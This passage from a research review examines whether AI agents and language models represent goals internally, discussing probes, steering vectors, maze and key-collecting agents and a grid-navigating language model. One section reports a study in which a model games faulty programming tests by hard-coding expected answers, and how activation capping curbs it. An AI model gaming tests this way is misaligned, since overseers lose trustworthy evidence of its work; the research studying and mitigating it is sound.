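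The weights do contain the information, because anyone can recover it by running a network on points from both tasks and checking which ones it sorts correctly. The experiment shows that a certain kind of classifier cannot identify the task from a list of weights. This is a much weaker claim than the conclusion that the goal is not encoded.

It is also only indirectly relevant to directions in activation space. Researchers who look for a direction usually study one network at a time, where each unit keeps its place and its sign from one input to the next. Pooling data across networks can hide a real code. In the FC2 cells of fruit flies, for example, the same position of activity means different headings in different flies, so a researcher who pooled the flies without correcting for this could easily conclude that the cells do not encode a heading. Moreover, a network that sorts points into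 clusters has a task but is not pursuing anything, so even a clear result would have been weak evidence about agents.

Rajcic and Søgaard have better evidence in a 2024 study by Mohamady El-Gaby and colleagues, who found cells in mice that track the animal's progress through a task. Rajcic and Søgaard take this to mean that a mouse can reach a goal without representing it explicitly. That is plausible, but the mouse can only end up in the right place if its brain distinguishes progress towards that place from progress towards others.

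### One record and two futures

The argument against this view is that agents that have behaved identically so far can differ inside, and that the difference can affect what they do later, as with Shah's two noughts-and-crosses programs. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out how much an observer can predict in such cases.

In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, A and B, and its goal is for patients to recover. It has learned exactly how often each treatment works, both overall and for patients with good or poor blood pressure. Hospitals now want to use it for patients who take a second drug that gives everyone good blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues construct two models of the world, either of which the system could have learned:

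| Patients who recover | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| without the second drug, both models | 40% | 60% |
| with the second drug, first model | 20% | 80% |
| with the second drug, second model | 80% | 40% |

The two models make the same predictions about everything in the records, but different ones about how patients with poor blood pressure would respond to each treatment if the second drug improved their blood pressure, which the records never show. A system with the first model would keep choosing B, while one with the second would switch to A. Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when the records allow an observer to rule out a choice. The records never allow this if the observer knows that something will change but not how.

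These theorems assume the observer knows that the goal is recovery, so they limit only what the observer can infer about the agent's beliefs. Bellot and colleagues show that if the goal is also unknown, the observer can infer nothing from behaviour about choices in a new environment without assuming some link between the agent's real goal and the recorded outcome. Suppose the agent has its own idea of health, which agrees with the recorded marker at least 90% of the time when the marker indicates health. The records then give the observer some information about what the agent will do, but not enough to rule out either treatment.

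As *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out, we can infer what a dog believes from what it does because we already have a good idea of what dogs want. With a language model, both beliefs and goals are usually uncertain. "Reduce training loss" is an obvious candidate for the goal, but it may describe the model's goals no better than "maximise genetic fitness" describes a dog's.

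An interpretationist can reply that the two medical systems have different dispositions even if their records so far are the same, because one would switch treatments and the other would not. If goals and beliefs depend on everything an agent would do, Bellot and colleagues' theorems limit what observers can know about them but do not undermine this definition. Observers can also learn more from a wider range of behaviour. *General agents contain world models* proves that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals, its policy is enough to reconstruct an approximate model of its world. The reconstruction becomes more accurate as the agent gets better at achieving these goals or can handle longer ones.

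The reply preserves the definition, but it gives researchers a good reason to examine a system's internals, because the two systems differ only there until someone prescribes the second drug. MacDermott and colleagues likewise suggest that reverse-engineering a network might reveal goals that their score would miss, though they considered behavioural methods more practical in 2024.

### What behaviour adds to an internal finding

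Interpreting a system's internal states still requires evidence from its behaviour. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that the same internal finding often fits several mental states, and that only behaviour in varied circumstances can tell them apart. For example, a lawyer may accept in court that a client is innocent without believing it. Belief and acceptance both guide what people say and do, and a probe could find a state that matches either. But acceptance changes with the practical stakes, whereas belief responds to evidence and stays the same across contexts.

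Friedman and Duede make a similar point about plans. While a language model writes a couplet, it may have an active feature for the rhyme "hat" but still write a line that could also end in "cat". Williams, a philosopher they discuss, takes the influence of "cat" as a sign that the model is not committed to "hat" in the way a person with an intention would be. They reply that people with firm plans also keep a backup plan. Both readings fit the same internal finding, but one could distinguish them by blocking the model's first choice and seeing what it does.

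They compare this with research on weakly electric fish, which find their way in the dark by sensing distortions in an electric field. Scientists first studied them with signals that covered the whole body. By watching the fish hunt, they learned that such signals come mainly from other fish, while signals from prey reach only a small part of the body. When they switched to these smaller signals, they found a filtering mechanism that the earlier experiments had missed. Dennett would agree that behaviour has this role, since he thinks an internal state can be a representation only because of how it helps regulate behaviour.

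*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a talk for a 2026 conference, applies Quine's and Davidson's arguments to AI systems and argues that several incompatible sets of beliefs and desires could make equally good sense of even an agent's behaviour and internal organisation together. The thought log that Chalmers hopes to build would then depend partly on its designers' choices. The talk proposes either giving up interpretationism or finding constraints strict enough to single out one interpretation. Curry (2020) instead argues in *Interpretivism and norms* that people attribute beliefs by many different standards, and that interpretationists should accept that what someone believes can be indeterminate between interpreters.

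How much this matters depends on whether the rival interpretations predict different behaviour. Choosing the simpler one leads to no wrong predictions if they agree about what the agent would do in every situation, just as a translator loses nothing by translating "gavagai" as "rabbit". But if they disagree about a situation that has not come up yet, as the two medical models do, one of them will turn out to be wrong, and a mechanism already inside the agent will determine which. Researchers could use a direction to find out in advance, but only if they had first established what it does in situations they could test.

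## What experiments on navigating agents have found

Navigation is a convenient test for these views because researchers can see where an agent is heading, move its target and check whether it changes course. Four studies have looked for goals inside a simulated mouse in a maze, an agent that collects keys, an agent that plays a game like Minecraft, and a language model that moves around a grid drawn in text.

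### A mouse with two goals

In goal misgeneralisation, an agent competently pursues something that coincided with reward during training but is not what its designers wanted. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) traces the maze example to the researcher Evan Hubinger, who in 2019 suggested a navigation task in which an agent could learn to seek a location instead of the object usually found there. Lauro Langosco and colleagues later trained such agents, rewarding a simulated mouse for reaching a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5 × 5 squares at the top right of the maze. When it was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes ran past it towards the top-right corner.

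Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined one of these networks, which has 3.5 million weights. They first ran it in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the corner split at a fork. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. A statistical model that used three distances correctly predicted the mouse's choice 82.4% of the time. The mouse was less likely to go for the cheese if it was far from the corner, many steps from the fork, or far from the fork in a straight line.

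The third of these, straight-line distance, is surprising because it ignores walls and so doesn't affect how soon the mouse can reach the cheese. Mini and colleagues infer that seeing cheese nearby activates the goal of getting it. The evidence for this is thin, because leaving out straight-line distance lowers the accuracy only to 81.7%, and in four of the 13 networks they compared, the distance had either no effect or the opposite effect.

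They then looked at a layer about halfway through the network. It has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations laid over the picture of the maze, for a total of 32,768 activations. By inspecting pictures of the channels, they found 11 in which a spot of activity moved with the cheese.

To test whether the mouse uses these channels, researchers replaced the channels' activations with those from another maze. The most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

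A second measurement in the appendix is less favourable. Over all the open squares of 30 mazes, swapping in channels from mazes with the cheese in random places changed the probabilities of the mouse's moves by 1.26% on average. When the cheese was in the same place, the swap still changed them by 0.88%, about 70% as much, so the channels must also carry information about something other than the cheese's location. Swapping 11 other channels picked at random changed the probabilities by about 0.6%. These averages understate the effect at the fork, because most squares in a maze offer no real choice.

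### A mark on a map

Mini and colleagues also edited the channels by hand. They picked a square and set the corresponding activation in channel 55 to +5.5. The mouse often headed for that square, so changing one number out of 32,768 partly redirected it. To measure the effect, they removed the cheese and calculated the average probability per step of following the shortest path to the chosen square. In 13 × 13 mazes, this was 0.647 after they edited channel 55 and 0.695 after they edited all 11 channels. With a probability of 0.65 at every step, the mouse would complete a ten-step path without a detour only about 1% of the time.

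Putting real cheese on the square worked better than any of the edits, so the network probably has other ways of tracking cheese. Squares far from the mouse's usual route to the top-right corner were the hardest to send it to.

Each channel has a separate unit for each place in the maze. "Cheese at square A" and "cheese at square B" are therefore roughly perpendicular directions in the layer's activation space, and no single direction represents where the cheese is. However, the network applies the same weights at every square, so "there is cheese here" may be close to a direction in the space of the 128 numbers for one square, like "push right from here" in the Sokoban network.

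As with the distance lists in the corridor, a linear probe can read the location from such a map, but adding the probe's vector doesn't move the mark. In a row of units with 1 at the cheese and 0 elsewhere, moving the mark from the second square to the fourth requires subtracting 1 from the second unit and adding 1 to the fourth. Moving a mark that started on another square would require a different vector.

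Mini and colleagues describe the channels as representing a goal, but they encode something closer to a belief about where the cheese is, and editing that belief can change the mouse's route without changing its goal. The channels also don't determine whether the mouse goes for the cheese. When the researchers copied in channels from mazes with the cheese at the bottom right, the mouse usually went towards the top-right corner instead of the marked place. The same kind of mark therefore guides the mouse in one part of the maze but has little effect in another.

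### The cheese vector and the top-right vector

The team also tried ordinary steering. They ran the network on a maze with cheese and on the same maze without it, both with the mouse at its starting square, and subtracted the second set of activations from the first to get a "cheese vector". Subtracting this vector for the rest of the run made the mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese in tests on 100 mazes. Alexander Turner, who supervised the project, points out that this is trivial at the starting square, because the subtraction just gives the activations for the maze without cheese. But the vector also worked when the mouse was elsewhere in the maze, and it worked on the other networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained, except for one that never went out of its way for cheese.

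Subtracting the cheese vector acts more like hiding cheese at one location than like removing the desire for cheese. In many mazes, it had the same effect as removing the cheese from the picture. A vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position, whereas a vector for wanting cheese should work wherever the cheese is. Adding the vector also failed to make the mouse seek cheese more, and Mini and colleagues don't know why. One possibility is that adding the vector strengthens an existing signal that cheese is present, while later layers respond only to whether there is a signal.

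To make the top-right vector, the researchers altered a maze so that a corridor led further up, to the extreme top-right corner, and subtracted the activations for the original maze from those for the altered one. Adding the vector drew the mouse to the corner, including in some mazes where it would otherwise have stopped short, but subtracting it had no effect. When Turner both added the top-right vector and subtracted the cheese vector, the mouse ignored the cheese and went to the corner. At 20 times the normal strength, the top-right vector mostly pushed the mouse down and to the left.

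Mini and colleagues suggest that the network tracks how high a priority the corner is, and that the vector raises this priority. If so, the vector would be a much better candidate for a direction that encodes wanting. But in one of Turner's tests, a vector from a small maze drew the mouse to the middle of a larger maze, not to its corner. This result fits better with the vector marking a place, since the corner of a small maze can lie near the middle of a large one.

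### Blue key, green key

Researchers at the University of Cape Town trained a smaller network on a game called Heist, where the agent has to collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to open locks and reach a gem. They then put the agent in a cross-shaped maze with one object in each arm and no locks. It could have gone straight to the gem, but 93% of the time it went to the blue key first. The keys were useful only for opening locks, so the agent was still pursuing an instrumental goal that no longer served any purpose.

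To find out how the network represents its target, the researchers put each object in turn at the end of the same corridor and recorded the average activation of every channel as the agent approached. The same channels were active for all four objects, but at different levels, so the blue and green keys did not have separate channels. As the agent walked, the levels for the different objects rose and fell together, with average correlations of 0.96 in one layer and 0.93 in the next.

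If the level of activity indicates the target, shifting the level might change the target. The researchers therefore added the same number to every activation in a layer:

| Layer | Number added | Object collected | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| late | 0 | blue key | 93% |
| late | +4.8 | green key | 94% |
| late | −5.8 | red key | 52% |
| early | +0.30 | red key | 75% |

Adding the same number to every unit means steering along the direction (1, 1, …, 1). Adding 4.8 to every unit in the late layer switched the agent almost completely from one target to another, and the agent could still find its way. Other methods, including vectors like those from the maze study, gave much less control.

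In the late layer, the red key is on the opposite side of blue from green, so the targets do not follow the expected order of blue, green, red and gem as the value along the direction increases. The researchers are unsure why, and they had to try many values to find the ones that worked.

They explain the main effect with another map. In these channels, activations are strongly negative at the places the agent still has to visit and rise to nearly zero once it has collected the object there. In one channel, the average rose from −12.6 to −0.8 over an episode. Adding a positive number to the whole layer therefore produces activations like those from later in the game, when the blue key is gone. If this explanation is right, the agent goes for the green key because it acts as if it already has the blue one, and its overall goal could be the same as before.

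The researchers tested the map by setting the activations to zero in three arms of the cross. The agent went down the fourth arm every time. When they moved the objects around, it still avoided the arms they had set to zero. This test is better evidence about how the network normally works than the uniform shift, because zero is an ordinary value for these activations, while the shifts pushed them outside their usual range. Most of the results come from one network at one point in its training.

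Linear probes could also identify the agent's current target, with 99.3% accuracy in the middle of the network. But in normal play the agent collects the keys in a fixed order, so the target is always the first remaining key in that order. A probe that only detects which keys are left would do just as well. A better test would apply the probe after a shift has sent the agent to the green key while the blue one is still there.

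### When the observation gives the answer away

*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent*, a preliminary report from 2025, describes an attempt to retarget an agent's search as Wentworth proposed. The agent is a transformer (the type of network used in most language models) with about 5 million weights. It plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, and earns rewards for many different achievements. Many of these depend on others. For example, making a pickaxe requires a crafting table, which requires wood. The researchers hoped these dependencies would lead the agent to represent its current subgoal.

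Researchers trained linear probes on an agent's activations to predict its next achievement, the next item it would gather, the next item it would craft, and the next square it would interact with. The probes were accurate, but so were probes trained on the agent's raw observation, a description of its surroundings and inventory. For example, if an agent without any wood is standing next to a tree, one can guess what it will do next without examining its activations. Steering with the activation probes' vectors did not make the agent pursue other goals.

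The researchers conclude that the agent does not seem to represent its goals explicitly, but neither result establishes this. If the next step is easy to predict from the observation alone, a probe on the activations has little room to do better, whether or not the network represents a goal. The comparison was more informative in Sokoban, where the agent's plan was hard to predict from the board alone. The failed steering is also weak evidence, because the best vector for reading a property is often a poor one for changing it.

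Poupart, Beynier and Maudet's *Policy Gradient Steering* (2026) found another reason why steering can fail. They trained a small network to walk across a grid by either an upper or a lower route. It took the upper route 43% of the time without steering, and 41% of the time with a steering vector made from the difference between the average activations on upper-route and lower-route runs.

The vector failed because of what happens at the fork. The network has no memory, so its activation there is the same whichever way it is about to go, and the difference between the two groups is zero:

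h(about to go up) − h(about to go down) = h − h = 0

The averages differ only because of the squares the agent visits afterwards. The vector therefore encodes being on the upper route, not choosing it.

Poupart and colleagues' own method starts from the actions. For each action in the recorded runs, they calculate how a small change in the activations would affect the probability of that action. They then average these changes, giving more weight to actions that led to the desired result:

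v = average of (return − baseline) × ∇ log π(action | observation)

Here π is the probability that the network takes the action, ∇ gives the change in activations that would raise the logarithm of π fastest, and the return measures how well the run went after the action. Subtracting the baseline, which is roughly the expected return from that position, makes the estimate less noisy. Adding v to the activations raised the share of runs that took the upper route to 82%, compared with 86% when the researchers retrained the network's weights. The agent's paths became only slightly longer, going from 4.36 steps to 4.54.

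A single vector can therefore change an agent's choice even when comparing average activations finds no difference. This makes the failed steering in Craftax less conclusive, although the Craftax agent can use past observations, so its activations at a fork could differ. In such a small grid, however, v might only make the agent more likely to step up at the start, rather than represent a preference for the upper route.

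### Changing the weights

The Craftax researchers had more success changing the agent's weights. They trained copies of the agent for another 50 million steps, rewarding each copy for a single thing, such as killing cows, making torches or placing stone on water, and penalising changes to the weights. They then copied only the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Copying 500 to 50,000 of the 5 million weights, depending on the task, was enough for the original agent to match the retrained copy.

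When the researchers transplanted the weights for two tasks together, the agent usually pursued both. Repeating the training for a task changed many of the same weights each time. Different tasks also shared some of their weights, and the overlap was large for similar tasks such as hunting zombies and hunting skeletons.

The transplant changed the agent's goal more clearly than the edits in the maze or the key game did. The agent still receives the same information about the cows but treats them differently. The small number of changed weights is less striking, because the penalty discouraged changing more. The experiment also shows where one can write a new goal, which need not be where the agent's existing goals are.

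The researchers suspect that the transplants strengthen reflexes, such as those for gathering coal, rather than change the target of a general search. They found no common set of weights that they could direct toward any chosen goal. If they are right, the agent's goals are dispositional, like those of the robot that delivers post by turning left at the photocopier. That would explain why vectors in activation space did not change them.

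### A language model on a grid

The language model in the fourth study gets its goal from a prompt. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B grids written as text, with symbols for walls, open squares, the agent and the goal. The model wrote out some reasoning before choosing each move. On 7 × 7 grids, 97% of its moves were on a shortest route to the goal, compared with 79% on 15 × 15 grids. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference.

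The model also reliably fetched a key when a locked door blocked its way. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs. When two routes were equally short and only one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key in 67% of runs. Like the agent in Heist, it has some tendency to pick up keys that no longer serve a purpose.

To find out what the model represents, Arghal and colleagues recorded its activations at the end of the prompt, before it began to reason. They joined each activation to the coordinates of one square and trained probes to classify that square as a wall, open, the agent, the goal or outside the grid. A linear probe was right 39.1% of the time and a non-linear one 75.7%. They concluded that the model encodes its map of the grid non-linearly.

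This does not follow, because a linear probe with these inputs could not have done the task well however the model encoded the map. For each label, the probe calculates a score

score = w · h + a·x + b·y + c

where h is the activation, x and y are the coordinates of the square, and w, a, b and c are weights for that label. The activation is the same for every square of a given grid, so it raises or lowers the score of every square equally. The differences between squares come only from a·x + b·y, which is the same for every grid.

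Suppose the goal has an open square on either side. For the probe to label the left-hand square and the goal correctly, the score for "goal" must rise relative to the score for "open" from that square to the goal. It must then rise by the same amount at the next step, so the probe wrongly labels the right-hand square as a goal too.

A corridor of five squares shows what is missing. Let the activation contain the goal's position g as a plain number, which is as linear as an encoding can be. The table compares a score that adds g to the position of the square with one that measures how far apart they are:

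| Score for "goal" | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 | Square 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| g + x, goal at 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| g + x, goal at 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| −(x − g)², goal at 2 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −4 | −9 |
| −(x − g)², goal at 4 | −9 | −4 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The first score is highest at square 5 wherever the goal is. The second is highest at the goal, but it expands to −x² + 2xg − g², and no weighted sum of x and g can produce the xg term, just as no weighted sum could recover the colour of an Othello disc. The non-linear probe, with 1,024 hidden units, can approximate that term. Much of the gap between 39.1% and 75.7% may therefore come from how the researchers posed the question.

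A fairer test would train a separate linear probe for each square, as in the Othello work, or train one to predict the goal's coordinates. The appendices include one test that is fair in this sense. Arghal and colleagues trained both kinds of probe to predict the number of steps from the agent to the goal, which is one number per grid and needs no coordinates:

| Probe | Variance explained before reasoning | Variance explained after reasoning | Average error before | Average error after |
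|---|---|---|---|---|
| linear | 42% | 47% | 3.40 steps | 3.13 steps |
| non-linear | 40% | 36% | 3.16 steps | 2.67 steps |

The linear probe explains slightly more of the variance, and the non-linear one has smaller errors on average. These results give little reason to think the model encodes distance non-linearly. They are not strong evidence for a linear code either, because routes are usually longer on larger grids, so the probes could have got part of their accuracy by detecting grid size.

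Research on other networks suggests that a linear map is at least possible. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Nolte and colleagues in which transformers trained on mazes linearly represented which squares were connected. In *From Memories to Maps* (2025), researchers decoded a transformer agent's location and the angle to its goal.

### Maps, plans and patches

The map that Arghal and colleagues recovered is imprecise. They report in a conference poster that, on the largest grids, only 7% of the squares the non-linear probe labelled as the goal were the goal, though most of the others were near it. The probe's overall accuracy fell from 75% to 60% after the model had reasoned.

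Arghal and colleagues used these decoded maps to investigate why the model makes wrong moves. It might not be trying to reach the goal, or it might be mistaken about the grid. Depending on the grid's size, 42 to 74% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the decoded map. The researchers take this as a sign that many of the failures come from inaccurate beliefs.

That is plausible, but the figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often a random move would count as correct. For example, if the goal is up and to the right in open space, two of the four possible moves are on a shortest route. Also, 61 to 87% of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map were correct on the real grid, so the model seems to have better information than the probe recovers.

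They also trained a decoder to predict the model's next ten moves from its activations. The decoder got the first move right 54% of the time using activations from after the model reasoned, compared with 40% using activations from before. But it got the first four moves all right more often with the activations from before reasoning, 13% of the time compared with 9%. Random guessing would get all four right 0.4% of the time.

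However, doing better than guessing is only weak evidence of a plan. Routes often continue in the same direction, so a decoder with only the goal's rough location could do much better than chance. The model also gets a new prompt with the updated grid before each move. Its fourth move can match the prediction because the same grid leads to the same choice, even if the model had not planned that far ahead. The decoder is a four-layer transformer, so it could compute part of a route from a rough map. The Sokoban probes were single weighted sums, so their results are better evidence of a plan.

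Finally, Arghal and colleagues replaced the model's activations on one 7 × 7 grid with those from another. The grids in each pair differed in the position of the agent or the goal and had different best moves. Replacing activations at one layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, even when they replaced the activations for the whole grid, but replacing them at every layer always changed it.

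The researchers conclude that the relevant information is spread across layers. This fits the results, since after a change at one layer the model can still use what earlier layers extracted from the original grid. But replacing the activations at every layer is close to showing the model a different grid, so the successful intervention reveals little about how the model represents its goal. Arghal and colleagues did not try steering with a vector for the goal's location, so their experiments don't show whether that would work.

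### The four agents compared

| Agent | What researchers could read | How the agent encodes it | What changed its course | What did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mouse | where the cheese is | as a mark on a map | moving the mark, subtracting the cheese vector, adding the top-right vector | adding the cheese vector, subtracting the top-right vector |
| key collector | the next target, and places still to visit | as levels of activity on a shared map | shifting all activations, setting regions to zero | vectors for particular objects worked much less well |
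| Craftax player | its next steps, but no better than from the observation | unclear | transplanting weights | the probes' vectors |
| GPT-OSS-20B | roughly where it and the goal are | unclear | replacing activations at every layer | replacing them at one layer |

The clearest goal codes are in the mouse and the key collector, and both are maps. This is partly because these networks process pictures with the same weights at every position, so their channels are laid out like the maze from the start. A transformer has no such layout, so a researcher looking in GPT-OSS-20B for a spot that moves with the goal would have no obvious place to look.

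Most of the successful edits to activations could have worked by changing how the agent represented its situation, such as where the cheese was, which keys were left, or what the grid looked like. The top-right vector may be an exception, if it raises the priority of the corner. Only the transplanted weights clearly changed what an agent did about the same situation. This makes sense for agents whose rewards never changed. The mouse never had to keep track of whether it was after cheese or something else, so training gave it no reason to represent that in its activations. It only had to represent what changed between mazes, such as the position of the cheese.

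GPT-OSS-20B is different because its instructions can change while its weights stay the same. Arghal and colleagues always asked it to reach the goal square, so a probe for that square cannot separate the model's goal from its knowledge of where the square is. A researcher could show the model the same grids and ask it to stay as far from the square as possible. The square's location would be the same under both instructions, so a direction that separated the two conditions would be a better candidate for the model's goal. If adding that direction made the model avoid the square on new grids when the prompt told it to go there, it would have changed the model's goal rather than its knowledge of where the square is.

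## What decoding and steering can prove about a goal

To argue that a network represents a goal, researchers usually show that they can read the goal from the network's activations or change its behavior by editing them. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) divide this evidence into three grades in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* and test all three on a simulated robot.

### Three grades of evidence

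The robot runs on a network called π0.5, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Its tasks include putting a certain fruit on a plate. Bhardwaj and colleagues looked for a representation of task progress, which they measured as the fraction of time remaining, from 1 at the start of an episode to 0 at the end. From weakest to strongest, their grades are:

- Weak decodability: a linear probe predicts the quantity on new examples of a familiar kind.
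- Strong decodability: the same probe, without retraining, still gives the right answer after researchers change the inputs that the quantity depends on.
- Steerability: moving the activations along the probe's vector makes the network act as it would if the quantity had really changed.

Progress was weakly decodable, with a linear probe near the start of the network's language component reaching an R² of 0.95. Bhardwaj and colleagues checked that even large non-linear probes did much worse on shuffled labels, so the probes were not simply memorising. But probes could also predict progress, though less well, from PaliGemma, the vision-language model that π0.5 is built on. PaliGemma had no robot training and no task to complete, so this kind of signal can exist in a network that isn't pursuing a goal.

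To test strong decodability, Bhardwaj and colleagues took recordings of the robot at work and swapped the noun in the instruction, for example from "pear" to "apple". A robot that is putting a pear on the plate makes no progress on a task about an apple, but the probe's predictions hardly changed. They then trained a second probe, deeper in the network, on recordings that included swapped instructions labelled as no progress. This probe responded to the swap, although its R² on ordinary recordings was only 0.33. They count this as strong decodability, which is generous because their definition requires a probe to cope with altered inputs without retraining.

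An appendix reports that when the instruction changed in the fruit task, the robot ignored the new word and reached for the original fruit in all ten episodes. The first probe was therefore the better guide to what the robot was doing. The second probe measured progress on the instructed task, which the robot was not carrying out, so a probe can pass the stricter test by tracking what the researcher thinks the goal should be.

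Steering failed when Bhardwaj and colleagues edited the activations to make the first probe's output show 20% more progress. The outputs of probes in later layers did not change, and the robot's movements did not become more like those from later in the task. They note that they tested only one direction, at one layer and one strength. There is also reason to expect a weak effect, because their edit is the shortest vector that changes the probe's output by the chosen amount, and its length is that amount divided by the length of the probe's weight vector. If the weight vector has length 10, a change of 0.2 takes an edit of length 0.02, which might be too small to affect later layers. The best vector for reading progress from the activations can also differ from the best vector for changing it, so the network may use progress in a way that this edit did not affect.

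The first probe is still useful as a monitor, because a monitor only has to predict failure, whether or not the network uses the signal. When the researchers blurred or partly covered the robot's camera images, the predicted progress stalled. On held-out tasks, a detector based on this stalling ranked a disturbed episode above a normal one 85% of the time.

### A direction that every model has

A direction can pass all three tests and still be no evidence of a goal. In the last layer of a typical language model, each possible next word has a fixed vector w, and the word's score is the dot product of w with the final activation h. If the model has to answer "A" or "B", then

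score(A) − score(B) = wA · h − wB · h = (wA − wB) · h

The odds of "A" over "B" depend only on this difference and on temperature, which controls how random the output is. The vector wA − wB is therefore a perfect linear probe for the model's choice on every input. Steering with it also always works, because adding it to h raises the difference by the square of the vector's length.

For example, let wA = (2, 0), wB = (0, 1) and h = (1, 1). The scores are 2 and 1, so at the standard temperature the model picks A over B 73% of the time. Adding wA − wB = (2, −1) to h gives (3, 0), which changes the scores to 6 and 0, and the model picks A 99.8% of the time. Adding this difference would also make A more likely in a model with random weights. An agent that chooses from a fixed list of moves has such a direction for each pair of moves if its last layer works in the same way. The architecture guarantees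 that preferences are linear in that layer, so finding a linear preference there is not evidence about how the network represents its goals.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, show that this way of choosing words is mathematically the same as a standard model in economics, in which a person adds random noise to the utility of each option and picks the highest total. The scores take the place of utilities. Buchanan and Foster separately tested whether the scores behave like the utilities of a sensible agent, by having twelve models choose between investments with different returns and risks. All twelve were risk-averse, and their rankings were almost perfectly transitive. But moving an investment to another position in the list could change its value to the model, and adding a clearly worse third option could change how strongly the model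 preferred one of the other two.

The direction wA − wB represents a preference for the answer "A", whatever "A" stands for. If a model chooses the safer investment and the researcher swaps the labels, the activation has to move to the opposite end of the direction, even though the model's risk preference hasn't changed. The preference vector in Gemma is better evidence, because its probe used a middle layer and the model wasn't choosing between labels. Changing the labels or the wording of the answer is a simple way to check whether a direction is more than a by-product of the output layer.

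### Cheating, declining and deciding

A probe can also detect something that merely tends to accompany a goal. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend. The researchers used recordings of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B working on programming problems with deliberately faulty tests, which the model could pass only by cheating, for instance by writing in the expected answers. They made one vector from moments when the model chose to cheat and another from moments when it explicitly declined to.

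The cosine between the two vectors was 0.35, although one might expect them to point in opposite directions. Both kinds of moment usually come late in the model's reasoning, shortly before it acts, so both vectors probably encode partly that the model is about to act. A probe that used only the cheating vector could therefore mistake an honest decision for a dishonest one. Meek and colleagues scaled the two vectors to the same length and subtracted one from the other, which removes what they share. The same precaution makes sense for goals. It is safer to compare an agent pursuing one goal with an agent pursuing another in the same circumstances than with an agent doing nothing in particular.

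### Why steering is unreliable

Steering vectors work well for some behaviours and badly for others. Earlier studies had also found that they have the intended effect on average, but do nothing on some questions and have the opposite effect on others. To find out why, Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested them in a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 36 sets of two-choice questions about the model's behaviour and personality. Each vector was computed in the usual way, as the difference between the average activations for answers that showed a behaviour and for answers that did not.

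Braun found that steering vectors are more reliable when the differences from individual training examples point in similar directions, and when the two groups of activations are well separated along the vector. Suppose two examples give the differences (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2). Their average, (1, 0), points in nearly the same direction as both. If they give (1, 0.2) and (−1, 0.2) instead, the average is (0, 0.2), which is 79 degrees from each of them.

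Goals could easily produce the second case. As with the agent that heads for a blue square, wanting cheese might mean a push to the left in one maze and to the right in another, and these pushes cancel out when averaged. To avoid this, a researcher has to find a layer, if one exists, where the network represents wanting cheese before it computes which way to turn.

Braun also made steering vectors from seven types of prompt. The vectors for a given behaviour pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, and a behaviour that was hard to steer with one type of prompt tended to be hard to steer with the others. The difficulty seems to come mostly from the behaviour rather than from a poor choice of prompt. Braun concludes that adding a vector is too simple a method for behaviours that the model represents non-linearly. That may be right, but the activation differences could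 also point in different directions because a set of questions mixes several behaviours, each with its own direction.

A steering vector can also push activations outside the range the network normally produces. Later layers were not trained on such activations, so a change in behaviour may be a side effect of the disturbance. A fixed vector makes this more likely because it has to be strong enough for the cases that need a strong push, and it then pushes all the others just as hard.

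Meek and colleagues compared fixed vectors with edits that depend on the current activation. Let v be a vector of length 1 that points towards cheating, and let p = v · h be how far the activation extends along it. The two kinds of edit are

fixed vector: p becomes p + s

cap: p becomes the smaller of p and a threshold

Here is how they might affect a model if s is −4 and the threshold is 2:

| What the model is doing | p before the edit | With the fixed vector | With the cap |
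|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary reasoning | 1 | −3 | 1 |
| about to cheat | 6 | 2 | 2 |

Capping and adding a fixed vector both reduce the second activation to 2, but only capping leaves ordinary reasoning unchanged. In the experiments, capping disturbed the activations less. It reduced cheating considerably without much loss of ability, and vectors from programming tasks also reduced cheating on other kinds of task. Capping seems to suit cheating because the signal was especially volatile just before the model cheated. Meek and colleagues suspect that brief spikes are a better warning than a high average.

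A cap still moves activations along a single direction, and only the size of the step depends on the situation, so its success is some evidence for a direction that encodes cheating. But cheating is a means to an end. We can't tell from a lower rate of cheating whether a model that stops hard-coding the expected answers still wants the tests to pass and will look for another way, or has lost interest in the tests.

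*RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether steering still helps when a task has several steps. In one part, the model has to decide whether to use a tool, ask for missing information or decline the request. With a small Qwen model, one steering method led to the right decision 42% of the time, compared with 40.5% for prompting alone. But it succeeded on the follow-up 16.25% of the time, compared with 24.5% for prompting. Across three models, prompting beat every steering method on both following instructions and follow-up success. A vector that improves only the first decision has not given the agent a new goal, because an agent with a new goal should keep pursuing it after that decision.

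### Keeping the goal and changing the beliefs

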